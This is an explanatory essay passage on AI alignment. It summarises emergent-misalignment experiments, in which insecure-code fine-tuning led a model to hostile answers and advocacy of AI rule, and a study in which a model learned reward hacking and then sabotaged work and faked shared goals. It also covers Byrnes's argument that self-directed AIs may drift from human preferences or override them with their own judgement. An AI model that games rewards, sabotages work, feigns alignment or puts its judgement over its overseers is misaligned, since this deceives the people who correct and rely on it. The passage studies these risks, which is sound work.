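Experiments on *emergent misalignment* give some evidence about motives. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI's place in the world. Afterwards, about 20 per cent of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were clearly harmful or hostile, including some that recommended AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

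In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it to teach a class about security. The broad change didn't appear, so the network seems to have generalised from the apparent motive for writing bad code. Researchers at OpenAI (2025) later found a direction in a model's internal activity that they associated with morally bad characters in its original training text. Strengthening or weakening this direction changed how misaligned the model's answers were. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

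Something similar can happen without deliberately harmful examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to do so during reinforcement learning. It also began to sabotage work and to pretend to share its developers' goals. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

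These results suggest that training a network on one trait, if it has already learned from human text, can also bring out other traits that go with it in people. That counts against the idea that each part of human values has to be taught separately, and against Bensinger's argument that an AI with half of human values would be under no particular pressure to acquire the rest. This could help developers if honesty and kindness spread in the same way, but restoring good behaviour in a model that previously had it is only weak evidence that they do.

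The bundles also make mistakes more serious. A company that accidentally rewards flattery might get a more manipulative assistant in situations that its training never covered. There is no reason to think that training on insecure code removed GPT-4o's knowledge of what people consider harmful. The experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences, but they also suggest that a network's knowledge about people strongly affects how its preferences generalise.

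### When an AI creates its own new situations

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much the AI does on its own. He describes open-ended discovery as a loop in which someone generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. Each round creates new options, so an agent running the loop causes its own distribution shift. Experiments still correct the agent's beliefs after the shift, but nothing comparable corrects its motives.

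In his version of the evolutionary story, a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. When she returns, she is surprised by what people want, even though she designed all their drives. Those drives have led to ice cream and indoor video games, and some people take Ozempic to change their appetite.

A commenter objected that developers give language models a far more detailed specification than Ev gave humans, including court judgements, works of philosophy and millions of personal stories. This difference is real, and it is why the human-like bundles of traits exist. Byrnes answered that the big shift he was worried about hadn't happened yet, so the good behaviour of existing models couldn't show whether their motives would survive it.

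Byrnes thinks the optimists' argument works best while people take part in every round of discovery and can say what they think of each new option as it appears. He doubts this will last, because people will eventually build AIs that can run the whole loop alone. Optimists may reply that an AI with good motives would use the loop only to solve the problems it was given. Byrnes considers that an open question, since the AI might also use it to rethink what it wants. Optimists may also hope to choose the AI's goals directly, by finding a concept such as human flourishing inside the network and making it the goal. Ev couldn't do that, but the concept would have to survive repeated changes of ontology without anyone correcting it, and Byrnes leans towards pessimism.

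He also questions whether following human preferences would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses because people in power want it, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that only followed those preferences would help with the research. If it tried to talk people out of it instead, it would be relying on its own judgement, and we couldn't conclude that this judgement was good just because the AI could learn what people want.

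Byrnes mentions that developers could avoid predicting where the loop will lead by giving AIs human-like social and moral drives, then accepting whatever the AIs came to value after learning and reflection. People already treat the next generation in roughly this way, without knowing what it will choose. But developers who did this would no longer be trying to extrapolate anyone's present utilities, because whatever the AIs ended up wanting would count as correct.
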